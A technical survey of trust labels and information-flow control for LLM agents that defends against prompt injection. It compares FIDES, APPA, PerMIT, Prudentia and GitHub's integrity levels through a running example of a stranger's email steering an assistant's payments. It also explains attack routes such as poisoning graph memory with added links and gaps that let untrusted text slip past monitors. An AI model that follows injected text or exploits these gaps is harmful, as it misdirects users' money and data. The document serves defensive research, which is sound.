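r = ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ τ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ τ(xₖ),

and r also becomes the new label of every store that f may write to.

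A tool's result is trusted only if the decision to call the tool, all the arguments and everything the tool may have read are trusted. Anything the tool writes gets the same label as its result.

If the planning model has read a stranger's email, its decision to call a tool is untrusted, and so is the tool's result, even if Alice typed every argument. If FIDES hides the email from the planning model and passes the tool only a name that an isolated model extracted from the email, the decision is trusted, but the result is still untrusted because the name is untrusted.

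The designer has to list the stores that each tool reads and writes, and can easily forget to list a store as read when the tool only adds to it. When a tool writes to a store, the formula replaces the store's old label instead of combining it with the new one. Suppose the assistant adds a line typed by Alice to a note that contains a stranger's text. If the designer lists the note only as a store that the tool writes to, the whole note becomes trusted. Listing it as a store that the tool also reads keeps the old label in the join.

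### Four calls by Alice's assistant

A stranger can influence a tool's result by getting his words into it or by determining which genuine record the tool returns. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the agent itself. In explicit propagation, fragments of a text reappear in what the agent produces, possibly transformed. In implicit propagation, the text controls what the agent decides to produce without appearing in it.

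The table applies the FIDES rule to four calls. In each one, the planning model hasn't read the stranger's text, so the decision to make the call is trusted.

| Call | Store read | Argument | Result | Stranger's words in the result? | Stranger's choice of record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search for a phrase from a stranger's email | The web, untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Yes, if it returns a page he wrote | Yes |
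| Company-directory lookup of a name from that email | The directory, trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | No, unless the tool repeats the query | Yes |
| Conversion of an amount on an invoice | Exchange rates, trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Yes, as a converted number | Yes, if the invoice also names the currency |
| Reading back a note written from untrusted text | The note, untrusted | Trusted file name | Untrusted | Yes | No, if Alice names the note |

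The web search results would be untrusted even if Alice had typed the phrase. The stranger's phrase adds to the risk because he can choose one that leads to a page he controls.

The stranger who writes the invoice has nearly complete control over the currency converter's output. If he wants the result to be £900, he only has to divide 900 by the exchange rate and put that amount on the invoice.

The note becomes untrusted when the assistant writes it, because its text was an untrusted argument. If Alice asks for it by name a month later, the decision to open it and the file name are both trusted, so the agent can treat the result as untrusted only if the label was stored with the note. The same applies to meetings that the assistant adds to Alice's calendar. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, stores a label with each saved item and restores it on retrieval.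 It also adds the label of any condition that led to the retrieval, so a trusted note becomes untrusted if the agent opens it only because of something in a stranger's email.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, is stricter. Until someone endorses an untrusted note, the agent receives it only as an opaque handle, a reference that it can pass to tools but can't read. Any tool argument given as a handle triggers a check, even if the hidden text is identical to an already trusted value. The check still makes sense in that case, because a stranger may have chosen which trusted value to repeat.

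FIDES gives all four results the same label, so the program can't later distinguish a result that a stranger wrote from one that a stranger only caused the tool to fetch.

The rule also misses cases where untrusted text leads the assistant not to act, because it labels only what the assistant does. If a stranger's email persuades the assistant not to update an old account number in a trusted note, the tool writes nothing and the note stays trusted. Costa and colleagues state their formal guarantee for secrecy, and it likewise covers direct flows of data but not what someone could infer from the steps an agent takes. They consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive to be practical.

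### A genuine directory entry that a stranger selected

The directory lookup is the hardest of the four calls to label. Suppose the company directory lists staff and approved suppliers, with their addresses and bank accounts, and only the finance department can edit it. A stranger's email mentions a supplier, and the assistant looks up the name.

The case for trusting the result is that finance wrote all of it, so it can't contain an injected instruction and the planning model could safely read it. The stranger can't add his own account number either, and can only choose among suppliers the company has already approved. If Alice just wants to know who the email is about, labelling the entry untrusted does very little to protect her and may stop the assistant from doing other work.

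The argument against trusting the directory's result is that the stranger may have chosen the payee. The directory can show that an account belongs to a roofing firm, but not that Alice owes the firm money. An outsider would gain little by sending her money to someone else's roofer, but a dishonest supplier already in the directory could bill her for work he never did. The same kind of lookup could also lead the agent to send a confidential file to the wrong colleague.

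How much the selection matters therefore depends on what the assistant does next. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call an argument "authority-bearing" if changing it can change whom or what the call reaches, or the authority with which it runs. Their examples are the recipient and attachment of an email, the participants in a meeting, the path of a file to write and the endpoint of a database query. The payee of a transfer clearly belongs on the list. For these arguments, the wrong record can do as much damage as a forged one, even if it is genuine. The selection matters much less if the assistant only shows Alice the entry or mentions the supplier's opening hours in a message to someone she named.

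Ameur and colleagues tested 50 calls in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material. In one, the user asks the agent to send a summary to her manager, and the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. A check based only on the value's source allowed all 50 calls. Their own system, IntentFlow, which also checks whether the user's request authorises the value, blocked all 50 and allowed all 50 harmless tasks in the same set.

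The harmless tasks matter because blocking the attacks alone was easy. A simpler check, modelled on CaMeL, required each value to appear word for word in the request. It also blocked all 50 wrong calls, but it rejected 16 of the harmless ones because users had written phrases like "my manager" instead of an address. IntentFlow resolves such phrases with a list that people maintain by hand.

These results probably overstate how well IntentFlow works, because the benchmark is synthetic and the researchers supplied correct descriptions of what each user had authorised. On a separate set of database endpoints, IntentFlow allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests, and 28 when it could ask a user who always answered correctly.

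The results also show a limit of the FIDES rule, which allows a call if everything the agent has read is trusted. In these 50 cases, the wrong value could come from an outdated directory or an old email thread, with no stranger involved. FIDES would catch a stranger supplying the name for a lookup, but not the model picking the wrong entry by itself.

A better label for the directory entry would have two parts, one for who wrote it and one for who chose it. The planning model could read any entry whose writer is trusted, but a payment would require both parts of the payee's label to be trusted. FIDES could support this because it works with any set of labels that has a join. Alice could then read the roofer's entry, but she would have to name the roofer herself before the assistant paid him.

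### Selection through the store itself

A stranger can sometimes influence which record a query returns, even when Alice types it. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that several people or agents can write to, and that use links between records to decide which ones to return. In the paper's example, an agent has to transfer money to whichever of two authors was born first. Another party with write access adds six links, which push an unrelated but trusted passage to the top of the results, and the agent pays the wrong author.

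If an attacker adds only links to a memory that selects records through a network, every record the agent reads still passes a check of who wrote it. In tests on one such memory, HippoRAG2, adding six links changed which records it selected for up to 50 per cent of the queries it answered through its network.

The FIDES rule covers this attack if the designer takes "may read" literally. The search tool reads the links as well as the records, so one untrusted writer makes every result untrusted. If the designer counts only the records that the tool returns, the rule does not stop the attack.

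The literal reading is safe, but it would make a shared memory almost useless for consequential actions. Discarding only the suspicious parts of the results also works poorly. When Fei and colleagues dropped every selected record within two steps of an untrusted link, the correct record survived for only 17 per cent of attacked queries, compared with 50 per cent with no defence. The attacker's links lead to the victim's own records, so the filter removed those too.

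Their alternative changes how the memory selects records, counting a writer's links only where they touch that writer's own records. An attack on Graphiti, another memory, had turned 70 per cent of an agent's 66 correct answers wrong, and with this rule all but one stayed correct. PerMIT uses a blunter method and lets trusted searches read only endorsed memory. Either approach could make a search result more trustworthy than the least trusted item in the store, but only because the untrusted material no longer affects the selection.

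### Functions written for each tool

The FIDES rule labels a tool's output as if any input could affect any part of it. A propagation function, the kind of labelling function Microsoft's gateway runs for each tool, can be more exact.

For the currency converter, the function could give the converted amount the original amount's label and the exchange rate the currency code's label. If Alice typed "euros" herself, she could trust the rate even though the original amount came from a stranger.

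When a tool saves a note containing untrusted text and returns the word "Saved", FIDES's general rule labels that word untrusted because the note's text was an argument. A labeling function for this tool could instead label the confirmation trusted and the note untrusted. This is safe as long as the tool always returns the same word.

For the directory, the function could record that finance wrote the entry and that the lookup used an untrusted name, but no function can make web search results trusted. The directory function would need a separate case for names that aren't in the directory, because the tool might return "No entry for" followed by whatever the stranger wrote.

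If an update makes the directory search the web when it finds no match, a function that trusts every entry will label web pages as trusted. A server that labels its own results can avoid this mistake because it can track which sources it used for each call. Microsoft designed its MCP labels to allow for this.

Generic functions take less work. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues used some functions written for single tools and others that worked for many, such as one that labels each item in a list. Microsoft (2026) notes in a May post that the Agent Framework's default, which combines the labels of a tool's inputs, needs no propagation code. This default labels the currency conversion correctly. It would mislabel the note unless the tool that reads notes also returns the stored label, because that tool's only input is a trusted file name.

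### Labels on single fields

Labelling each field separately helps with the converter, because the rate and the amount come from different sources. It doesn't settle the directory case, because the stranger's name selected the whole entry, including both the account number and the telephone number.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the origin of each argument and output field separately. A value derived from others inherits their origins. Each value a tool returns gets a new identifier, unless the software connecting the tool certifies that it passed an existing value through unchanged. This lets the program follow an account number through several tools.

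Following influence this closely can reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. In a test with one local model, blocking risky calls that untrusted data could have influenced stopped every AgentDojo attack, but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 76.8 to 13.6 per cent. Checking each call's effects against the user's request also stopped every attack, and the model still completed 64.6 per cent of ordinary tasks. The comparison may understate a little how well trust labels can work, since the first check treats everything a tool returns as untrusted, even results from a company directory. Still, it suggests that a program should use influence to decide which calls need a closer look, rather than block every call that untrusted data could have influenced.

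### The lowest trust of any ancestor

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes a monitor that records a session as a graph. The graph links each tool call to the data it used as arguments and the data it returned. To judge a new call c, the monitor follows the links backwards and takes the lowest trust it finds:

trust(c) = min τ(u), over all data items u among the ancestors of c.

By default, the monitor blocks a call whose trust is below that of a trusted tool's output. Suppose the assistant tries to pay the supplier it found in the directory. The payment uses the directory entry, and the lookup that returned the entry used a name from the stranger's email. The email is therefore an ancestor of the payment, so the monitor blocks it, as FIDES would.

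The two designs differ when a stranger's text prompts a call but supplies none of its arguments. Chinaei's design links data only to the calls that used it as an argument. Alice typed the payee and the amount of her landlord's payment herself, so that payment would have no untrusted ancestor under the minimum-trust rule. FIDES also counts the label of the decision to make the call.

Fields can have their own trust levels, but only if the integrator, the person who connects the tool, supplies them. A contact's name might be trusted while the email address, which an outsider provided, is not. Any field without its own level takes the level of the whole record, and Chinaei acknowledges that field labels add no security in that case.

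The graph may also mishandle fields. Chinaei defines a link from each field to the record it belongs to, but no links that point to a field. Following the links backwards from a field therefore never reaches the lookup that fetched the record. If the assistant pays an account number taken from a single field of the directory entry, the monitor would treat that field as trusted and miss that the stranger's email influenced the lookup. Adding a link from each lookup to the fields it returned would fix this.

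Chinaei tested the monitor on three scenarios that he built by hand, each ending in an email that the monitor should block:

- The monitor refuses to let the agent read a protected file. The agent infers from the refusal that the file exists and tries to email this fact to someone. Chinaei calls this causality laundering, and the monitor catches it by linking each refused call to the next call.
- The agent passes text from an untrusted email through a formatting tool, then tries to send the result to the finance department.
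- The agent looks up a contact and tries to write to the untrusted address in the entry.

The monitor blocked all three, and a simpler baseline blocked none. The software has 45 unit tests, 34 of the graph and 11 of complete scenarios. None of these tests used a language model, so they show that the code follows its rules but not how a real agent would behave. They also don't measure the false alarm rate, which could be high because the monitor links any call that follows a refusal to that refusal and blocks it, even if the call is harmless.

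The baseline was very weak because it accepted any value that had appeared earlier in the session, whatever its source. Chinaei says explicitly that it isn't a version of FIDES. With the same labels on the data, FIDES should refuse all three emails if it treats sending mail as consequential. The formatted text would inherit the label of the email it came from, the contact's address would be an untrusted argument, and the agent would have tried to report the protected file only after reading a stranger's instructions.

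## How one untrusted result affects the rest of a session

The model chooses each tool call based on everything it has read so far, so a stranger's email early in a task can influence every later step. Costa and colleagues therefore give the session its own label, the context label, which combines the labels of all the messages in the history.

### The context label

Write cᵢ for the context label after the i-th message and ℓᵢ for that message's own label. The session normally starts as trusted, because FIDES trusts the developer's instructions and the user's request by default. After that,

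cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊔ ℓᵢ.

In the simplest version of the design, each call the model requests and all of its arguments take the current context label. This is cautious, but nobody can show which words in the context led the model to write a particular account number.

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to pay her £900 rent to the account number in a note she typed, find out when the plumber is coming, and email Bob the time. The notes app records that she typed the note, so the program treats it as trusted.

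| Step | What happens | Label of the new result or call | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice makes her request | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | The assistant reads the rent note | Trusted | Trusted |
| 3 | The assistant reads the plumber's email | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4 | The assistant checks Alice's calendar for a clash | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 5 | The model requests the rent payment | Untrusted, so **the program blocks it** | Untrusted |
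| 6 | The model requests the email to Bob | Untrusted, so the program blocks it | Untrusted |

The first legitimate action to fail is the rent payment in step 5. The plumber's email had nothing to do with the rent, and the assistant had already read the account number in Alice's own note. But the email was in the context when the model wrote the payment request, and a malicious email could have made it write a different number.

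In step 4, the label spreads to harmless data. Even if Alice wrote every calendar entry, the result is untrusted because the model decided to look at the calendar after reading the email.

With two trust levels, the context label can fall only once, and reading trusted material afterwards does not raise it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite set of labels, if a call needs more trust than the context has, no further reading can satisfy the requirement.

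The order of the steps matters. If the assistant had paid the rent straight after step 2, the payment would have gone through. Paying first is a good habit when the tasks are independent, but it doesn't help if Alice wants to know what the plumber charges before paying the rent.

### Over-tainting and low-water-mark systems

The blocked rent payment is an example of over-tainting, because no attacker influenced it. The same problem arose earlier in operating systems. Biba's 1977 report includes a low-water-mark policy, under which a running program's trust level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read. The program can then no longer change anything with a higher trust level.

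LOMAC, which Timothy Fraser presented in 2000, brought this policy to Linux. It treated data from the network as low-integrity, so a program that read a download could no longer modify protected system files. This stops a malicious download from using the program to damage the system, but it also stops a harmless program from changing those files after it reads an untrusted file. Under such policies, a program may even open a protected file, read something untrusted, and then be unable to finish writing.

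Over-tainting causes fewer problems in an operating system because many programs run briefly and do one job. If a text viewer loses its privileges after opening a download, the user can still start another program to edit a protected file. Alice's assistant is more like one long-running program that reads the web, opens her mail and pays her bills.

### Hiding untrusted results in variables

FIDES tries to prevent the context label from falling in the first place. When a tool returns a result, the program does the following:

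1. It compares the label of each part of the result with the context label.
2. If a part is less trusted than the context, the program stores it in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the history.
3. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call.
4. Before checking the policy, the program replaces the name with the stored value and its original label.

In Alice's task, the model would see a variable name such as `#email_1.body#` instead of the plumber's text. The context would stay trusted, and the rent payment would go through. An isolated model could extract the time of the visit into a second variable, which the assistant could send to Bob if the policy allowed an untrusted message body.

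Hiding results this way also assumes that the planning model can do its job without reading them. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, followed by a fixed reply, would complete it whatever the data contained. The sequence can refer to variables, so forwarding three emails to a manager is data-independent, but doing the jobs on a to-do list is not, because the assistant has to read the list to know which tools to call.

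Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that 5 per cent of the workspace tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with about 43 per cent in Slack and 44 per cent in banking. For data-dependent tasks, the model can open a variable and accept that its context becomes untrusted, or the program can show the model a short answer, such as yes or no, under a less strict policy.

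GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names, which delayed or blocked tasks. In one banking task, the user wanted to know the price of a New Year's gift, but the program had hidden the transaction descriptions. The model guessed that the gift was the only transaction dated 1 January and reported its amount. The guess was right, but a real account could easily have had several payments that day.

### Counting only the inputs that mattered

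Another remedy is to let the model read everything and then check whether it needed the untrusted parts. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes this to counter "label creep", the tendency of combined labels to become unnecessarily restrictive.

Let x be the prompt, C all the documents in the context, and y the model's output. For a more trusted label L′, let C|L′ be the documents that are at least as trusted as L′. The method accepts L′ if

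U(y given x and C) − U(y given x and C|L′) ≤ λ.

U measures how well the context supports the output, and λ is the largest drop in U the designer will accept. Siddiqui and colleagues define U as negative perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a high probability to each successive word.

For the rent payment, the program first runs the model on everything and gets a payment request. It then removes the plumber's email and the calendar result, and measures how likely the model is to produce the same payment request from only Alice's request and her note. The probability should hardly change, since the note contains the account number. The program then runs the model again on the trusted material alone and uses the new payment request, which it can label trusted.

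The second run is essential for security because a stranger's text might have shaped the first output, and changing that output's label wouldn't remove the influence. The program generates the final request without the untrusted documents, so a badly chosen λ mainly risks a worse answer rather than an attacker's words under a trusted label.

The method assumes the original labels are correct and trusted material is enough to produce a useful output. It also treats the context as an unordered set of documents, whereas the messages in an agent's session depend on one another. If the assistant summarised the plumber's email in an earlier message, the program has to remove the summary as well as the email, which it can do only if the summary kept its untrusted label.

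Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on synthetic personal details, news articles and conversations between agents and tools. On all three datasets, it found the exact label in at least 75 per cent of cases and improved on the most cautious label in at least 50 per cent. In over 85 per cent of cases from the agent conversations, its label was more permissive than that of a baseline that asked the model to predict the label. These results are encouraging, but the tests did not measure how many more tasks an agent could finish. The method also needs extra model runs and access to the probabilities the model assigns to words.

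### Recovering with APPA

APPA addresses what an agent should do after a refusal. Before each call, it works out what the context label would be after the result arrives. If the label would fall, the agent has to explicitly accept the lower label or find another way to make the call. Alice's assistant would learn at step 3 that reading the plumber's email would prevent it from paying the rent.

If APPA refuses a call, it shows the agent the permitted routes that remain. Some apply only to rules about the order of work, such as a rule that a manager must approve an invoice before it is paid. When the context is too untrusted, the agent can ask an approved person or program to allow that exact call, or use a registered tool that replaces the untrusted content with a checked version. Allowing the call doesn't raise the context label, so the next payment needs its own approval.

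A disposable child branch can prevent the fall in the parent's context label. At step 3, the program would copy the conversation into a child, which starts with the same label as its parent. The child would read the plumber's email and return the time of the visit in a predetermined format, such as a date and an hour. The program would then discard the child's conversation, and the parent could pay the rent without having read the email.

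The branch has to start before the parent reads the untrusted result. A child created at step 5 would inherit the untrusted label and could not make the payment either.

APPA also assumes that someone has decided which returned values may count as trusted. Kravchenko and colleagues leave this decision to whoever deploys the system, and a value stays untrusted if nobody has made it. The fixed format can prevent the child from returning a paragraph of instructions, but an attacker could still make it return the wrong hour. Trusting the value may be reasonable when it is the time of a plumber's visit, but when it is an account number, the format check gives almost no evidence that the number is correct.

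Discarding a branch doesn't undo its actions. If the child sends an email, APPA keeps a record of it, but the email has still been sent. Branching also requires control over what enters the model's context, so a company can't add it just by putting a gateway in front of its tools.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES on AgentDojo with a basic planner that used the same policy checks. When the four suites are weighted equally, FIDES completed 50.0 per cent of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 41.9 per cent for the basic planner. With o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, the figures were 60.8 and 44.4 per cent. Costa and colleagues describe these differences as 8 and 16 per cent more tasks, but those figures are percentage points. In relative terms, FIDES completed about 19 per cent more tasks with GPT-4o and 37 per cent more with o1.

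Without policy checks, the basic planner completed about 84 per cent of tasks with either model. So hiding untrusted results recovered some, but well under half, of the tasks that the checks had blocked. A stricter policy would probably have reduced completion further, since the tests did not use the labels on payees and amounts.

Hiding results in variables can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the travel suite with GPT-4o, the basic planner with checks completed 73 per cent of tasks and FIDES completed 41 per cent. The policy allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context, so hiding the results brought little benefit and made the tasks harder for the model. The gap was smaller with o1, where the basic planner completed 75 per cent and FIDES 68 per cent.

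*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) later tested how much an agent could do if it knew the rules. Its system, Prudentia, is built on top of FIDES. Prudentia tells the model about the labels and the policy for each tool, and requires the model to explain its plan before opening a hidden variable. The model can also ask the user to approve the hidden content instead of each later action. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that each design completed without human approval, averaged over five runs.

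| Model | Basic planner with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 35.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

FIDES beat the basic planner by 11 to 15 points with every model, which supports the 2025 result. Prudentia did better than FIDES with the three reasoning models but worse with GPT-4o, presumably because its instructions are harder to follow. With GPT-5 and unlimited approvals, the basic planner completed 72.3 per cent of tasks, FIDES 78.9 per cent and Prudentia 80.0 per cent. Prudentia therefore helped mainly by reducing how often the agent had to ask for approval. Across the tasks it completed, Prudentia needed an average of 7.3 approvals per run of the benchmark, compared with 41.3 for FIDES.

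These runs contained no attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed the user would approve every request in a successful run. Prudentia also used far more text. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.38 US cents for the basic planner with labels, 1.54 for FIDES and 3.86 for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs, which are tiny compared with the cost of a fraudulent payment.

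CaMeL plans before it sees any tool results, which limits the ordinary tasks it can complete. Sequeira and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, it completed 31.0 per cent of ordinary runs and blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks. Progent, which checks calls against written rules, completed 93.7 per cent and blocked 88.4 per cent. CaMeL's low completion rate is partly due to AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, in which the agent may have to change its plan after reading something.

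Agent-Sentry scored 95.1 and 94.3 per cent in this comparison, but Sequeira and colleagues had fitted its rules to the same runs they tested it on. On held-out runs, the rule-based version allowed 87.1 per cent of ordinary runs and blocked 93.2 per cent of attacks. They did not test FIDES, so these results can't show which design is better.

AgentDojo probably understates how much a context label hinders an agent over a long session. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that its tasks are short and often end soon after the agent reads something and acts on it. They therefore built Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office scenarios in which later steps depend on what the agent is still allowed to do. They also used AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks covering poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data.

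The tests used three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with ordinary prompts and with "chaos" prompts that encouraged the models to follow instructions in the data. The table gives the range across all models and both kinds of prompt. The FIDES column combines two configurations. Both track labels and check calls, and one also hides untrusted results.

| | APPA | FIDES, as configured for the test |
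|---|---|---|
| Bench-Corp: tasks completed | 87–91% | 36–46% |
| Bench-Corp: attacks that succeeded | 0% | 26–35% |
| AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | 64.2–76.7% | 24.2–74.2% |
| AgentThreatBench: attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0–30.8% |

The large Bench-Corp gap is weak evidence of how FIDES performs in general, because APPA's team wrote the scenarios and configured FIDES. The FIDES policies also lacked rules that the scenarios tested, such as exactly who may receive a document.

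A better comparison is APPA with and without its own recovery features. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion on Bench-Corp fell from about 88 per cent to 56.5 per cent without child branches, and to 35.0 per cent without the list of permitted routes. No attacks succeeded in either case. In long tasks, then, labelling seems to reduce completion in large part because agents have no way to continue after a refusal. Independent researchers would need to repeat this on tasks that APPA's team didn't design.

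### Influence through decisions

Untrusted text can determine which tool the agent calls without supplying any of the arguments. Suppose Alice's request mentions both her landlord's account and her electricity company's. A stranger's email could cause the agent to pay the electricity bill twice, using only account numbers and amounts that came from Alice.

Designs that track only the arguments can miss this. Agent-Sentry's first stage assumes that at least one argument of an injected action must have come from an untrusted tool, and the second electricity payment has no such argument. Agent-Sentry also checks the order of the calls, so it might still detect something unusual, but it would lack its main evidence. The context label catches the payment if the model has read the email.

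FIDES has a subtler gap when it hides text but leaves its structure visible. In one of Costa and colleagues' sample runs, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. FIDES hides the channel names and the messages, but the model can still count the messages in each channel, so it finds an empty channel and adds her to it. The context remains trusted, yet anyone who can post a message can influence which channel the model chooses.

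That is harmless when all the channels are internal, but it would matter if one included people from outside the company. The designer could prevent it by labelling each whole list of messages untrusted, so that the model sees a single variable and can't count the messages. The agent would then have to reveal something about the hidden lists to do the task.

The formal guarantee behind FIDES has the same limit, since it does not cover the agent's choice of which sequence of calls to make. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which concerns the sequence the agent actually makes. If two sets of data differ only in their secrets, running that sequence on both must leave everything public the same.

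Noninterference is a stronger property. Applied to trust, it means that changing untrusted data cannot change any trusted result, even by making the program take a different path. The LLMbda calculus, a small formal language published in 2026 for describing agents, has a proof of noninterference for both trust and secrecy. The proof is "termination-insensitive", so an attacker may still be able to affect whether the program finishes.

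The stronger guarantee would rule out the Slack example, but it would also rule out much useful work. Costa and colleagues say that enforcing it for secrecy would essentially mean forbidding any call that might write somewhere public after any call that might have read a secret. The weaker guarantee is a reasonable choice for an office assistant if its designers check what the model can infer from counts, dates and other visible details before they let a payment depend on them.

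### Labels on memory

When Alice starts a new session, the conversation history is empty and the context is trusted again. This is the simplest way to recover from an untrusted result, and it is safe as long as the new session includes nothing from the old one.

Many assistants save notes about the user and load them into later sessions. If the assistant saves the plumber's account number on Monday, the note must still have its untrusted label when the program loads it on Friday.

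Keeping the label can make over-tainting much worse, though. If the program loads all its notes at the start of every session, one untrusted note makes every session untrusted from the first step, and the assistant can no longer even pay the rent. It is better to load untrusted notes only when a task needs them and keep them in hidden variables, much as PerMIT does with its handles. An assistant using APPA could read them in a child branch.

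When a conversation becomes too long for the model, many agents replace the older part with a summary. The summary must keep the context's old label even if it doesn't mention the plumber, because the model wrote it after reading his email.

A label stored with a note in memory has no effect unless a policy checks it when the note is used. In AgentThreatBench's memory tasks, the FIDES configuration that only tracked labels and checked tool calls did not check what passed from memory to the user. It completed all 150 runs with ordinary prompts, but 103 of 150 attacks succeeded with the chaos prompts. APPA checked this path and stopped every attack, but it completed only 71 of the 150 runs with ordinary prompts.

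## Two levels of trust or more

The plumber's email stopped Alice's assistant from paying her rent and from emailing Bob, although a message to a colleague usually carries much less risk than a payment. With only two trust levels, the program could not treat the plumber as trusted enough for the message but not for the payment. A third level would make this possible if the two actions required different levels of trust.

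### Binary labels, ordered scales and partial orders

A binary label marks data as trusted or untrusted, while an ordered scale ranks it on three or more levels. When the program combines data from several levels, the result takes the lowest of them.

In a partial order, for some pairs of labels, neither label ranks above the other. Suppose one label means that only Bob could have written the text, and another that only the plumber could have. Alice trusts Bob about meeting times and the plumber about his own charges, so neither label is higher in general. If the assistant merges text from both men, the result gets a third label, "Bob or the plumber", which is lower than both.

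The two-part labels for directory entries, which record who wrote an entry and who chose it, are also partially ordered. For example, an entry that finance wrote and a stranger chose is neither more nor less trusted than one that a stranger wrote and Alice chose.

### When an extra level changes a decision

Suppose the assistant uses four levels, from 3 for Alice's own notes down to 0 for a web page by an unknown author. The table compares two policies. One requires at least level 2 for every consequential action, and the other requires level 3 for a payment but only level 1 for an email to Bob.

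| What the assistant has read | Level | Any action, threshold 2 | Payment, threshold 3 | Email to Bob, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note that Alice typed | 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bob's document | 2 | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| The plumber's email | 1 | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| An unknown author's web page | 0 | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Under the first policy, a binary label would give exactly the same decisions, with levels 2 and 3 called trusted and levels 0 and 1 untrusted. This is still true when the assistant combines sources. For levels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ and a threshold t,

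min(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) ≥ t exactly when every ℓᵢ ≥ t.

The program can therefore reduce each level to trusted or untrusted at the start, and it will never decide differently as a result.

The second policy needs three levels because it treats Alice's note, the plumber's email and the web page differently. Bob's document and the plumber's email still get the same decision for each action, so the fourth level has no effect until some action has a threshold of 2. In general, k different thresholds can distinguish at most k + 1 levels.

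The program could instead store two binary labels for each item, "trusted for payments" and "trusted for mail". These can express everything the second policy needs. They are also more flexible than a scale, because Alice can trust a source for payments without trusting it for mail.

Unused levels can still be worth storing. With the finer labels, Alice's employer could change a threshold next year without relabeling every old note.

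### GitHub's five levels

The main deployed example is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents in response to repository events, such as a new issue. A maintainer describes the job in ordinary language and puts the settings at the top of the same file. The product has been in preview since February 2026. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), in March GitHub replaced an on-off lockdown setting with `min-integrity`, which sets the lowest integrity level of content that the agent may see.

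GitHub's documentation defines five levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Pull requests that a maintainer has merged, and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests in public repositories that don't come from a fork (a separate copy of the project); everything in private repositories; recognised bots |
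| Unapproved | Content by contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including content by people with no link to the project |
| Blocked | Content by users whom the maintainers have blocked |

The first four levels can serve as thresholds. Blocked content never reaches the agent, even when the threshold is "none". Maintainers can also raise or lower the level of individual items and authors, for example with an approval label, a reaction or a list of trusted users.

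A gateway between the agent and GitHub checks every item that a tool returns and removes those below the threshold before the model sees them. The maintainer decides in advance which changes the agent may make, such as posting a comment, and lists them in the workflow file. GitHub calls these changes "safe outputs", and the software blocks all others. FIDES, by contrast, lets an agent read an untrusted result and then restricts what the agent can do.

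The single scale is a simplified view of a more general system. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that each label is a set of tags, and the program enforcing the rules only checks whether one set contains another. A tag can name a repository, as in `approved:myorg/web-app`. Such tags allow a partial order, since content approved in one repository need not count as approved in another. The enforcing program doesn't interpret the tags, so GitHub can add a new source, such as a chat service, by writing only the code that labels its data.

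If a maintainer sets no threshold, the software uses "approved" for public repositories and no filter for private ones. The lack of a filter makes little difference, because everything in a private repository already counts as at least approved unless a maintainer has marked it as less trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a private issue, the complaint therefore counts as approved too.

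### Thresholds for different jobs

GitHub recommends choosing the threshold by the job:

- "Merged" or "approved" for agents that change code.
- "Approved" for agents that respond to maintainers and other trusted people.
- "Unapproved" for agents that sort issues from the wider community.
- "None" for detecting spam, as long as someone reviews the results before anything acts on them.

GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining a public repository, gives agents with lower trust thresholds fewer permitted actions. Its sorting agent, Repo Assist, reads content from "unapproved" upwards and mainly adds labels and comments. Agents that change code run as separate workflows with a threshold of "approved" or "merged". The extra level lets the sorting agent read a contributor's issue while keeping it from the coding agent. With one binary label for both, either the sorting agent would miss the issue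 or the coding agent would read it.

The separation is weaker if the coding agent reads what the sorting agent wrote. The guide lists `github-actions` among the bots whose content is approved, and workflows on GitHub normally post under that account. If a contributor's unapproved issue led the sorting agent to post a misleading comment, the comment would presumably be approved even though the issue was not, which breaks the combining rule. Giving the comment the lowest trust level of anything the sorting agent had read would fix this.

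GitHub Next also recommends "merged" for agents that review or restructure code, so that they never see outsiders' unreviewed work. That suits restructuring, but a review agent's main job is to read unmerged changes, and at this threshold the gateway would remove the pull request it was supposed to review.

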